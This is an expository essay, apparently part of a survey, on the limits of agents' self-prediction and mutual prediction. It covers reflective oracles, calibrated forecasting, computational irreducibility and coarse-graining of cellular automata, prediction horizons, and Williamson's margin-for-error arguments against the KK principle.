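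Wyeth and colleagues have two replies to Foster and Young. One is that the class of games is countable (its members can be numbered), so it does not include games whose payoffs have been altered by arbitrary real numbers. The other is that the oracle can create the ties that randomly changing the payoffs would destroy. The players' prior includes programs that sometimes run forever without choosing a move, and the odds the oracle assigns to these programs are not completely fixed.

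For example, suppose the bonus for matching on heads is exactly one cent, so the matcher is indifferent if *q* is 1/2.01, or about 49.75%. Suppose also that the matcher currently assigns 1% probability to programs that never choose a move, and that all the others contribute 49.5 percentage points to the probability of heads. If the oracle treats the undecided programs as playing heads about a quarter of the time, they contribute the remaining quarter of a point, and the two moves have equal expected payoffs.

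A fair objection is that the first reply excludes Foster and Young's case instead of answering it, since a number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certain to be one that no program can compute. The restriction may be harmless for programs playing a game with payoffs in whole cents, but the argument then depends entirely on the second reply, which requires beliefs to match payoffs with extraordinary precision. The belief that produces a tie when the bonus is one cent does not produce one when the bonus is a ten-thousandth of a cent larger. An oracle can achieve this match because it answers the queries of all programs consistently at once, including those of these two players with these payoffs. Players who formed their priors in any ordinary way would have no reason to arrive at it.

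An approximate oracle would not need exact ties, because a player who randomises at slightly wrong odds loses very little. Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that builds an oracle through successive approximations. At step *k* it looks for answers to the first *k* queries, to a precision of 2^−*k*, that are consistent when the programs run for *k* steps. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and changes earlier answers. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell whether a given answer will still change, so a player who has to move now has no guarantee that its response is close to the best.

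The assumption that all players share one oracle is harder to defend. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical and find it hard to justify. Without it, the grain of truth can disappear. They note that for any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle makes it computable. So the mismatcher could use its oracle to play an infinite sequence of heads and tails that no program could produce with the matcher's oracle. The matcher's prior would assign that strategy zero probability, just as if there were no oracles. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. The objection matters little for an agent that uses one oracle to predict itself, but it seriously weakens the claim that separate agents will learn to predict each other.

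### A public forecast instead of an oracle

Calibration offers a way to reach equilibrium without an oracle. Kakade and Foster describe a process in which a deterministic, continuously calibrated procedure publishes a forecast of everyone's next move. Each player privately rounds the forecast at random and plays a best response to the rounded version. Suppose the forecast gives the mismatcher a 49.5% chance of playing heads. The matcher rounds this to 49% or 50% with equal probability. At 49% the matcher plays tails, and at 50% the moves tie and a fixed rule selects heads. The matcher thus plays heads half the time and loses only half a cent a round compared with always playing tails. A one-cent bonus for matching on heads would not change this behaviour, so the process does not depend on exact ties.

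Kakade and Foster prove that the published forecasts are rarely far from an approximate Nash equilibrium. Foster and Hart describe a related process in which the players themselves play close to one in almost every round. The players still share the forecast, but each could compute it from the history of play. Nachbar's theorem does not apply, because the players have no beliefs about each other's complete strategies. They have a forecast of just the next round, which is guaranteed to be right only on average.

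The process can also be very slow. Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, prove that an efficient algorithm for this kind of calibration could be turned into an efficient method of finding approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games, which computer scientists widely believe does not exist. "Efficient" here means that the total running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of outcomes and of the precision. The problem does not arise for a single yes-or-no event, for which Foster and Hart give a very simple procedure. But an agent that has thousands of options, or that must forecast many other agents at once, may have no practical way to compute a forecast that remains accurate once it is published.

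## Can an agent predict a coarse description of its own dynamics?

An agent that never reacts to its own forecasts may still be unable to compute them in time. If there is no shortcut for predicting a long internal process, the agent can learn the exact outcome only by running the process. But agents seldom need exact outcomes, and it may be enough to know that memory will run out by noon, or which of two options the agent will choose. Some of the clearest evidence on whether such coarse questions are easier to answer comes from cellular automata, which are simple enough that researchers can search whole families of them.

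### Simple rules with no known shortcut

An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight digits, one giving the next value for each pattern, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight digits read as a binary number.

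| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next value under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under rule 158 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When rule 158 starts from a single 1 among 0s, the next four rows are 111, 11101, 1110011 and 111011101. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that every even-numbered row repeats 1110 and ends with an extra 1. Row 1,000 is therefore 1110 written 500 times and then a 1, and we can write it without computing the 999 rows before it. Simulating *n* rows takes time proportional to *n*², but writing row *n* directly takes time proportional to *n*. Rule 30 produces an irregular triangle from the same start, and Zwirn and Delahaye saw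 no comparable formula for it.

Stephen Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their appearance. Class 1 automata settle down, class 2 automata repeat or form nested patterns, class 3 automata look random, and class 4 automata produce small structures that move and collide. Wolfram conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no real shortcut to computing their later rows.

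In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram also used this idea to explain free will. The parts of a brain presumably follow definite laws, but if their combined behaviour is irreducible, no law gives a person's decision more directly than the process of deciding. Wolfram strongly suspects that this is the "ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will". Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, cite Selmer Bringsjord's objection that a will can appear free without being free. The objection matters less for self-modelling, which concerns only what an agent can foresee.

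Wolfram allows that irreducible systems often have some "superficial" shortcuts. In an example that the online encyclopedia MathWorld quotes, rule 110 sometimes produces a few structures that are far apart, and one can then skip ahead a limited number of steps.

### What a proof of irreducibility would need

Zwirn and Delahaye's definition makes the conjecture precise. Let *T*(*n*) be the time that the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach row *n*. An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row *n* for any given *n* also produces, on the way, a series of intermediate results from which one fixed conversion program can recover rows 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. As *n* grows, the time for recovering row *n* must become negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average time per row in the simulation. Without this condition, the conversion program could compute each row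 from scratch, and the intermediate results would not need to resemble the rows.

To prove that irreducible automata have no method significantly faster than simulation, we can modify any program that computes row *n* so that it pauses at each intermediate result to recover the corresponding row. The pauses add negligible time, and the modified program is a step-by-step simulation. It cannot be faster than the fastest simulation, so the original program cannot be significantly faster either.

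The definition is demanding. If *T*(*n*) grows as *n*², the time for recovering row *n* must grow more slowly than *n*, which is too short to write out the row's roughly 2*n* cells. The intermediate results must therefore already contain nearly the whole row. Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, including rules 30 and 110, the powers of 2 written in decimal, and the prime numbers in order, but leave open whether any particular process meets the definition. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a brain or a planning program is irreducible.

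### Lloyd's argument about decisions

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proves without relying on Wolfram's conjecture that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders it predicts. A decider is anything that takes in a problem and answers yes or no by a process that a computer could simulate. Suppose that every decider has a time limit, and that failing to answer in time counts as a no. If a general method could predict every decider's answer within the limit, a decider could apply the method to itself and give the opposite answer in time, like the program built to defy a predictor with a deadline. The method's prediction for that decider would then be wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

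Lloyd concludes that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself. This is right for a method that must work for every decider and every problem, but the proof does not show that any particular decision is hard to foresee. Lloyd acknowledges that one can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time. He also notes that if a method may make mistakes, better methods can keep lowering the failure rate. But the proof does not support his claim that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, because it establishes only that every fast method fails in some cases.

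Lloyd's own example shows that an agent's choices can still be predicted at a coarse level. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife already knew what he would order. She did not need to simulate his brain, and he could have made the same prediction by remembering his previous lunches.

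Krumm and Müller consider a harder case, a cook named John who knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. He may make a Canadian omelette if he thinks of his late wife, or pho if he remembers a trip to Vietnam. They conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the outputs of every program will usually have to simulate each program step by step, however much time it has. A computer that reliably reproduced John's choices would then have to contain something corresponding to his memories. They call this property computational sourcehood, but they could not settle the conjecture. The conjecture concerns exact reproduction, so even if it is true, predicting only whether John will use the stove might require much less than a step-by-step simulation.

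### Blocks of cells

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether automata that look irreducible have coarse descriptions that are easy to predict (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, 2004). They divide an automaton's row of cells into blocks of *N* and give each block a coarse value, such as 1 if all its cells are 1 and 0 otherwise. They look for a second automaton that predicts the coarse values without using the values of individual cells. One step of the second automaton corresponds to *N* steps of the original, so a block's next coarse value can depend only on that block and its two neighbours.

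Suppose the original automaton turns three neighbouring blocks *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ into a new middle block *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) after *N* steps. Let *P* be the function that gives a block its coarse value, and *g* the rule of the second automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld require that, for all blocks,

*P*(*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *g*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃))

On the left, we run the original automaton and then coarsen the result. On the right, we coarsen first and then run the second automaton. The two results must always agree, so two rows with the same coarse values now must have the same coarse values at every later coarse step.

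Rule 146, which looks random, has a coarse description that we can check by hand. Take blocks of three cells, and call a block full if it is 111. Rule 146 produces a 1 only from the patterns 111, 100 and 001. For three neighbouring cells all to become 1, the five cells around them must consist of three overlapping patterns from this list. If the first pattern is 100, the second has to start with 00, so it is 001. The third then has to start with 01, and no pattern on the list does. If the first pattern is 001, the second has to start with 01, which is again impossible. The first pattern must therefore be 111, so the other two are also 111 and the five cells are 11111.

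In the same way, five neighbouring 1s can come only from seven, and seven only from nine. So the middle block will be full after three steps if and only if all three blocks are full now. This is rule 128 applied to blocks, and rule 128 has a simple shortcut. A block is full after *t* coarse steps if it and the *t* blocks on each side were full at the start. For example, a stretch of 30 full blocks with non-full blocks on both sides will be gone after 15 coarse steps, or 45 steps of rule 146.

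Most ways of coarsening do not keep enough information to predict the coarse description's own future. Suppose we call a block of three cells occupied if it contains at least one 1. Under rule 146, the blocks 111 111 111 leave 111 in the middle after three steps, but 010 010 010 leaves 000. All three blocks start occupied in both cases, but the middle one is still occupied only in the first. Knowing only which blocks are occupied is therefore not enough to predict which will be occupied three steps later.

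The coarse forecast for rule 146 is always right but soon contains very little information. If the first row is random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, a block is full after one coarse step only if nine cells all started as 1, which has a probability of 1 in 512. After five coarse steps, the probability that a block is full is about 1 in 8.6 billion. The forecast for almost every block is then "not full", which covers seven of the eight possible patterns and all of the random-looking behaviour.

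In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a coarse description can leave out. The first kind soon stops affecting the cells. In rule 146 with blocks of six cells, the differences between the patterns in two pairs die out within a few steps, so the 64 patterns can be reduced to 62. This loses almost nothing, but the coarse version is as complicated as the original. The second kind keeps affecting the cells but not the coarse values. In rule 146, changing one pattern that is not full into another can make a difference that spreads without limit, although the full blocks stay the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld turned a complex rule into a simple one only by discarding details of the second kind.

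The rule 184 example is closer to the descriptions people use every day. If a 1 is a car and a 0 an empty stretch of road, rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which each car moves forward whenever the space ahead is free. The coarse description groups the cells into blocks of two and records only whether each block contains zero, one or two cars. These three values follow their own rule and show where the traffic is jammed, without recording each car's position.

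### Rule 110 and the search for better descriptions

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 swapped. But one can predict less than the number of successes suggests, and rule 110 is an example.

Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless coarse-grained it to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 at the first step and stays 0. They assigned the value 1 to the block 01010 and 0 to all other five-cell blocks.

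The description works because rule 110 can never produce 01010. In the table, 11100 is the only five-cell block that produces 010. Since 01010 contains 010 twice, overlapping at the middle 0, the seven cells that produce it would have to both start and end with 11100. The third, fourth and fifth of those cells would then be both 100 and 111, which is impossible.

The coarse version of rule 110 correctly predicts that the pattern 01010 will never appear after the start. It doesn't predict which of the other 31 patterns will appear, and its prediction is the same whatever computation the automaton is running. Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. They also found more detailed versions of rule 110, such as one that merges 1,131 of the 4,096 twelve-cell patterns into others. These versions are still as complex as rule 110 because they leave out only details that stop mattering on their own.

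Other universal automata have more informative coarse versions. Albert and Culik designed one with fourteen possible values per cell but left part of its rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by having cells keep their values wherever it was unspecified, and found a coarse version with four values in which nothing ever changes. It records where three kinds of lasting structure are, but not the more complicated activity around them. They also describe an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit, with the letters following rule 110 and the digits following rule 128. Anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits easily. The example is artificial, but a computer's clock similarly advances at the same rate whatever program is running.

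These cases show that a universal system can have predictable coarse properties. They do not quite show the same for systems that are irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, because Israeli and Goldenfeld treat universality as enough for irreducibility, while Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether rule 110 is irreducible.

*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search to larger blocks. For blocks of seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to give each pattern a coarse value of 0 or 1. The algorithm assigns the values one at a time and discards a partial assignment as soon as it violates the condition, so a laptop can cover every case. The search found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells. In 32 of these, as with rule 110, the coarse version predicts only that some pattern will never return. In another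 12, the coarse values never change. The original 16 exceptions still had no known coarse version, but nobody had proved that none exists with larger blocks.

Israeli and Goldenfeld expect nearly every automaton to have some coarse version if the blocks are large enough. The rule for large blocks has an enormous table, but a very short program can generate it from the original rule, so the table must be highly regular. They support this expectation with numerical experiments but have no proof. Many of these coarse versions would again be of the trivial kind, because larger blocks have more patterns that can never return.

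### Approximate and learned descriptions

We can also allow the coarse version to be approximate. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes a method that gives each block a coarse value according to how common its pattern is. Its example is the glider, a small shape in Conway's Game of Life that moves diagonally across the grid while cycling through four forms. With blocks of three by three cells, a single coarse cell moving diagonally can represent the glider. *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (Jain and Nichele, 2023) applies this kind of method systematically to automata in one and two dimensions. However, the coarse version may not determine its own future. When two gliders collide, for example, the result depends on their exact timing and form, which the coarse cells leave out.

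Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a reason such descriptions are useful. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the Game of Life cell by cell and would not need the concept of a glider. An observer with limited power can do better by learning what kinds of objects appear and how they behave. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure separately how much structure a limited observer can learn from some data and how much of the data still looks random to it. In a chaotic system, such an observer cannot predict the exact state far ahead but may learn how often each kind of state occurs.

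Other recent experiments test instead whether a neural network can learn an automaton's one-step rule. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), the networks never saw the results of certain patterns and had to infer them from their effects on later rows. One of the rules was rule 30, which has no known coarse version. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), a network learned rule 110 from rows of 32 cells. These networks still have to apply the learned rule once for every step, so their success is not evidence against irreducibility.

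Failures in such experiments are not evidence for irreducibility either. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) tested networks on eight-by-eight grids. Each network received eight frames and had to predict the next eight. The networks that predict one step at a time got at least 77% of cells right one step ahead, but the best of them got all eight frames right only 64.2% of the time, and no other model in the comparison did so more than 18.9% of the time. Small errors are enough to cause this. Eight frames contain 512 cells, so a network that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently, would get all of them right only 60% of the time. It would do far better if it only had to predict roughly how many cells were 1.

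### Quantities that average out and quantities that amplify

An agent's decision is a coarse variable, since an enormous number of internal states lead to the same yes or no, but that alone does not make it predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition suggests testing whether all the states that fit the agent's current coarse description of itself lead to the same later decision. Breuer's theorem allows an agent to measure many coarse facts about its present state, but those facts may not determine what it will do next.

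Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a northern and a southern route by simulating 10,001 short journeys and taking the route that wins more often. Each simulated journey independently favours the northern route with probability 0.52. Before running them, the robot can predict with about 95% confidence that between 51% and 53% will favour the north. It can also be more than 99.99% sure that it will go north, because the differences between the journeys average out.

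Now suppose the probability is 0.5. The robot can predict the share of northern wins just as accurately, at between 49% and 51%, but it can't predict which way it will go. Because it follows the majority, a single simulated journey may reverse its choice. Whether a decision is predictable can therefore depend on how closely matched the options are, even if the agent always decides in the same way.

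Differences can grow further if each choice affects the next. If the robot plans a trip with ten such close choices in a row, and each determines which streets it considers next, it may end up with any of 1,024 plans. If every plan needs about the same number of simulations, the robot may still be able to predict the electricity it will use for planning to within 1%, because its energy use, unlike its choice of plan, doesn't depend on the fine details of the calculation.

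Averaging also relies on the simulations having independent errors. If all 10,001 simulations use the same traffic report, an error in the report shifts them all in the same direction, and adding more simulations will not remove the shift. An agent that treated the simulations as independent would be much too confident about both the share and the decision.

An agent can sometimes predict an amplified quantity by reading the detail that determines it. Suppose the robot settles ties with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting number into a long series of bits. If the generator is secure, no efficient method can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance without the starting number. An outsider can therefore learn only the odds, but the robot can look up the number, run the generator ahead and find out how it will settle the next tie. To do this, the robot must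 read one small part of its state exactly, but it doesn't need a complete state self-model.

Systems that settle into one of several regimes fall between these cases. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system that ends up in one of two regions and moves about irregularly within it. A coarse description can specify the region and ignore the path. Habits may be similar. Someone who has taken up running may be unable to predict in the first week whether they will keep it up, because a cold or a rainy weekend could decide it. A few months later they can predict it well, though not how far they will run on a given day. Lloyd's lunches were similarly predictable because many different trains of thought led to the same order. John's breakfasts are harder to predict because one passing memory can change the result. An agent can use a policy self-model learned from past behaviour to identify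 which of its decisions are like Lloyd's and which are like John's.

### Can an agent know how far ahead it can predict?

An agent would benefit from knowing how far ahead it can trust its forecasts. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that no agent can work this out in general. The agent consists of a reasoner, a predictor with limited precision and an internal model. Its prediction horizon is the longest time for which its forecasts stay within some tolerance of the truth, whatever the starting state. The paper's main proposition is that a consistent reasoner cannot compute this horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments in which small errors grow exponentially.

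The word "arbitrary" is important. The proposition denies that one method can find the horizon in every such environment, which is compatible with an agent knowing its horizon in each environment it actually meets. Ganguly's own formula gives the horizon for a known system as

*T* = (1/λ) log(δ/(*C*ε))

Here ε is the initial error, δ the tolerance, λ the rate at which errors grow and *C* a constant. Consider a process that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole-number part. Any small error doubles too, so λ is log 2 and *C* is 1. If the initial error is one millionth and the tolerance one tenth, *T* is about 16.6, so the forecast is good for 16 steps and fails at the 17th. An agent can easily calculate this limit for its own predictor. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

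Ganguly nevertheless applies the conclusion to an agent that simulates a single chaotic system, which does not follow from a claim about all environments. The argument also uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent reasoner of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but such a reasoner can still prove that errors double at every step.

Even the general claim has a gap. Its proof is a sketch that relies on the halting problem, which we can fill in with environments where a number stays fixed until some program stops and then doubles at each step. An agent's forecasts eventually fail if the program stops and stay good forever if it doesn't, so a method that gave the horizon in every such environment would solve the halting problem. But the proposition leaves out environments where the program never stops, because errors don't grow in them. In the rest,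 the error must eventually exceed the tolerance. An agent that can run a slower and more precise simulation can continue until this happens and so find its horizon, except in borderline cases where the error almost exactly equals the tolerance. No general method can decide, however, whether the forecasts will ever fail.

The horizon also depends on what the agent tries to predict. After 17 steps of the doubling process, the agent can no longer predict where the number is. But for almost every starting number, it can still predict that the number will be below one half about half the time over the next million steps.

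## Do degrees of belief restore self-knowledge?

An agent that cannot say exactly what will happen can often still give accurate odds, and it could treat its own states the same way. If knowledge needs a margin for error, the woman who warms up through the morning cannot know that she feels cold at the last moment when she does. But she could judge it 80% likely that she feels cold, and act on that. Williamson replies that being 80% likely on her evidence is also a condition with a boundary, so her feeling cold can be 80% likely without her being able to tell that it is. He also argues that people can know something even when their own evidence makes it very unlikely that they know it.

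### The unmarked clock

Older examples of people who know things without realising it are easy to dispute. In one, an examinee thinks he is guessing but is drawing on forgotten lessons, and a critic can deny that he knows the answers. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) gives a more structured case. Someone looks from a distance at a clock face with a single hand and no marks. Suppose the hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and she can exclude only those more than *k* steps from the true one. To find how probable a claim is on her evidence, we give all 60 positions equal probability and then discard the ones she can exclude.

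Suppose *k* is 1 and the hand is at 20. She knows that it is between 19 and 21. If it were at 19, she would know only that it was between 18 and 20, and if it were at 21, only that it was between 20 and 22. So 20 is the only position at which she knows that the hand is between 19 and 21. She cannot exclude any of the three positions from 19 to 21, so the probability on her evidence that she knows this is 1/3. In general the probability is 1/(2*k* + 1). If *k* is 50 on a dial with many more positions, she knows that the hand is within 50 steps of its true position, but the probability that she knows it is less than 1%.

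She can improve the odds by claiming less. Suppose she claims only that the hand is within *k* + *m* steps of 20. She would know this wherever the hand was at most *m* steps from 20, because every position she could not exclude would then fit inside the wider range. There are 2*m* + 1 such positions among the 2*k* + 1 that she cannot exclude, so the probability that she knows the weaker claim is (2*m* + 1)/(2*k* + 1). For *k* = 5, this gives:

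| Range claimed | *m* | Probability that she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 | 0 | 1/11, or 9% |
| 14 to 26 | 1 | 3/11, or 27% |
| 13 to 27 | 2 | 5/11, or 45% |
| 12 to 28 | 3 | 7/11, or 64% |
| 11 to 29 | 4 | 9/11, or 82% |
| 10 to 30 | 5 | 1, or 100% |

When *m* reaches *k*, she knows that she knows. Each further level requires another *k* steps. She knows that the hand is within 5 steps of 20, knows that she knows it is within 10, and so on. At the sixth level the range is 30 steps either way, which covers the whole dial.

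The probabilities are very low because they concern the most precise claim she knows, whose range has no extra width. If we divide every step into 60 without improving her eyesight, *k* rises from 5 to 300 and the probability that she knows the most precise claim falls from 1/11 to 1/601. But on either dial, she has to widen her range by about nine tenths of *k* to be 90% sure of knowing something. The extra *k* for each level is therefore a better measure of the limit than the fraction 1/(2*k* + 1).

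Williamson argues that being unsure how good her eyesight is would not help her enough, although it might help somewhat by letting her hope that it is better than it is. If her margin is equally likely to be larger or smaller than she needs, the probability that she knows the most precise claim is still at most one half.

### The boundary of "probably"

Now suppose *k* is 5 and she wants to know whether the hand has reached 30. If it is at 26, she cannot exclude the positions from 21 to 31. Nine of those eleven come before 30, so on her evidence it is 82% likely that the hand has not reached 30. If the hand is at 27, that probability is 73%. The probability is therefore at least 80% only when the hand is at 26 or earlier. When the hand is at 26, six of the eleven positions she cannot exclude meet that condition, so it is only 55% likely on her evidence that the probability is at least 80%.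 She can be sure that it is only if the hand is at 21 or earlier.

Giving up certainty has moved the boundary but not removed the doubt, which is still limited to positions near the boundary. When the hand is anywhere from 10 to 19, she knows that it has not reached 30, and she knows that she knows this.

Williamson extends the result from knowledge to rational belief, so it can be rational to believe something even when one's evidence makes it almost certain that the belief is not rational. Smithies resists the general argument by separating what people have justification to believe from what they can believe on that basis. Limited powers of discrimination restrict people's actual beliefs, but their evidence might still support the right conclusion about itself. This may save an ideal of perfect access to one's evidence, but it does not help an agent that has to act on the beliefs it can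 form.

Small doubts about one's own knowledge also add up. In another of Williamson's models, a person knows each of many independent facts and is almost certain of knowing each one. If the probability of knowing each fact is 99% and there are 500 facts, the probability of knowing all of them is less than 1%, even though the person knows them all. An agent whose self-model has 500 separate, well-supported entries could be in the same position.

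### Must someone who knows also know that they know?

The clock is a counterexample to the KK principle, which holds that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. The principle has many defenders. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, note that it seems incoherent to say "It is raining, but I won't take a stance on whether I know that it is." If the principle is true, nobody who knows it is raining needs to say this. Fawell, in *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK*, disputes the inference from the oddness of such sentences to the principle.

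Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend the principle by treating knowledge as a flow of information. Williamson explains their approach in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*. On this approach, a viewer's state carries the information that the hand is between 15 and 25 if, in normal conditions, she is in that state only when the hand is in that range. Suppose the hand looks to her to be at 20 but is at 22. If conditions are normal, she knows that it is between 15 and 25. She would know this wherever in that range the hand was, so she also knows that she knows it.

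Williamson has a model with the same components and the opposite result. The viewer again knows exactly how the clock looks to her, but the further the hand is from where it appears to be, the less she knows about its position. If it looks to be at 20 and is at 22, she knows only that it is within 5 + 2 steps of 20, or between 13 and 27. So if the hand looks to be at 20 and is at 20, the probability that she knows it is between 15 and 25 is again 1/11, despite her perfect knowledge of how the clock looks.

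The two models differ on whether a small error is a reason to allow for a larger one. If a thermostat's sensor is never wrong by more than half a degree, an error of 0.3 degrees is no reason to allow for one of 0.8, so a program that knows its reading and this limit can go through any number of levels without widening its range. Williamson's model is more natural for eyesight, where larger errors are less likely but there is no cutoff.

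Williamson also objects that what counts as normal can change, so conditions may be normal without it being normal that they are. He adds an argument from symmetry, which supposes that the viewer sees equally well all round the dial and cannot detect some small rotation of the scene, including how it looks to her. If being undetectably different were transitive, any series of these rotations would also be undetectable, and since a long enough series reaches every position, she could exclude none of them. Stalnaker and Greco can avoid this only if she can distinguish her own state from every slightly rotated version of it. Williamson finds that implausible for people, and compares her state to blood pressure, which people have to measure even though it is a fact about their own bodies. It is much less implausible for a program that reads a whole number from a register.

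Das and Salow rely on how people find out what they know. Someone who wonders whether they know a friend's address usually thinks about the address, not about themselves. Das and Salow's rule is to move from a claim to the conclusion that one knows it. Anyone who starts from something they know will reach a true conclusion, but it might be true by luck. In their example, Mr Magoo judges the heights of trees to within 5 inches, so he knows that a 100-inch tree is at least 95 inches tall, and he concludes that he knows this. Had the tree been 98 inches tall, he would have drawn the same conclusion, but it would have been false, because he would have known only that the tree was at least 93 inches tall.

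Das and Salow answer that the possible mistake counts against Magoo only if it has the same basis as his actual belief. They think it doesn't, because his actual belief rests on something he knows, while the mistaken one would rest on something he merely believed. Williamson replies that sharing a basis is transitive, so on a symmetrical clock face either all positions share one basis or no two of them do. Even if Das and Salow are right, Magoo would announce just as confidently that he knows in front of either tree, so someone deciding whether to rely on him would learn nothing from the announcement.

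Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, keep both the KK principle and the margin for error by applying them to different kinds of knowledge. Perception needs a margin, but reflection on what one has perceived is not a further act of perception, so it need not add another *k* steps to the margin. This seems right for a program that reads the range reported by its camera software, because reading the report adds no error. But whether the report amounts to knowledge depends partly on where the hand is, and the program cannot read that from memory. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* similarly defends luminosity for belief but not for knowledge.

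Another argument against the principle does not involve perception. *Taking a chance on KK* (Goodman and Salow, 2017) discusses a man who will flip up to 1,000 fair coins in order and stop at the first heads. The first coin will land heads. Unless people know almost nothing about the future, you can know that he will not reach the last coin, so there must be a lowest-numbered coin that you know he will not flip. Say it is coin 31. You then know that coin 30 will not land tails, since he would go on to flip coin 31 if it did. Plausibly, if a fair coin is going to be flipped, nobody can know in advance that it will not land tails. So if you know that you know coin 30 will not land tails, as the principle requires, you can infer that he will not flip coin 30. This contradicts the assumption that coin 31 is the lowest-numbered coin you know he will not flip.

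Goodman and Salow find that a defender of KK can keep the principle by weakening the plausible assumption so that it applies only when you know that the coin has a substantial chance of landing tails. The defender must then accept that you may know something without realising that it has a substantial chance of being false.

Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, think that people who reject the KK principle refute it by their own example. Their character Dudley knows that he has hands but sincerely denies that he knows that he knows, and so on through 100 levels. If the principle were true in its plain form, knowing that he has hands would give him all 100 levels, and he would know that his denial is false. But he believes his denial, and he never believes what he knows to be false. A defender can answer that Dudley knows the further levels in some other frame of mind,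 though they argue that this fails for someone who points at his hands while making the denial. Their argument doesn't depend on any margin for error, so even an agent with perfect instruments could be unsure what it knows because it has the wrong theory of knowledge.

### What the further levels are worth

Williamson imagines a case in which an action is rational for Hamlet if and only if he knows some fact. Hamlet does know it, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he does not. Williamson concludes that Hamlet should act, and that if he doesn't, he has a good excuse but not a justification. On this view, there is a correct answer about what Hamlet should do, but he is in no position to find it.

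Most decisions are easier than Hamlet's. If a technician may safely cut the power whenever the hand is between 15 and 25, and the hand is at 20, the probability that cutting the power is safe is 1, however likely or unlikely it is that she knows this. That likelihood does matter if her instructions are to cut the power only when she *knows* the hand is in that range, because she cannot reliably tell whether she is following them. An instruction she could follow with certainty would have to allow a further margin of *k* steps.

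Coordination is a harder case. Goldstein and Hawthorne report an argument by Greco about two generals who will attack only if each knows that the other will, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The KK principle would make this knowledge much easier to get. Without it, if the generals rely on reading an unmarked clock, each further level of knowledge widens their margin of error by *k* steps, and the margin soon covers the whole dial. A signal that is either clearly on or clearly off would avoid this problem.

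More levels of knowing that one knows do not always make knowledge better, however. In *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, Salow describes someone who counts 350 people in a lecture room, where a careful count can easily be out by 5. If the count is right, they know that there are between 345 and 355 people, and know that they know there are between 340 and 360. A reliable oracle then tells them that they did not miscount by 1 to 5. Together with what they already knew, this lets them conclude that there are exactly 350 people, and they can know at very many levels that there are at most 355. Yet the oracle has not ruled out any case with more than 355 people, so they have no better reason than before to rely on there being at most 355.

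One could object that the oracle's answer should lower their confidence in the original range, since it rules out only possibilities within that range. Salow therefore changes the example so that the oracle says they did not overcount and did not miscount by 1 to 7. If likely errors follow a bell curve, the probability that there are between 345 and 355 people then rises from 91.9% to 94.0%, and they still gain the extra levels very easily.

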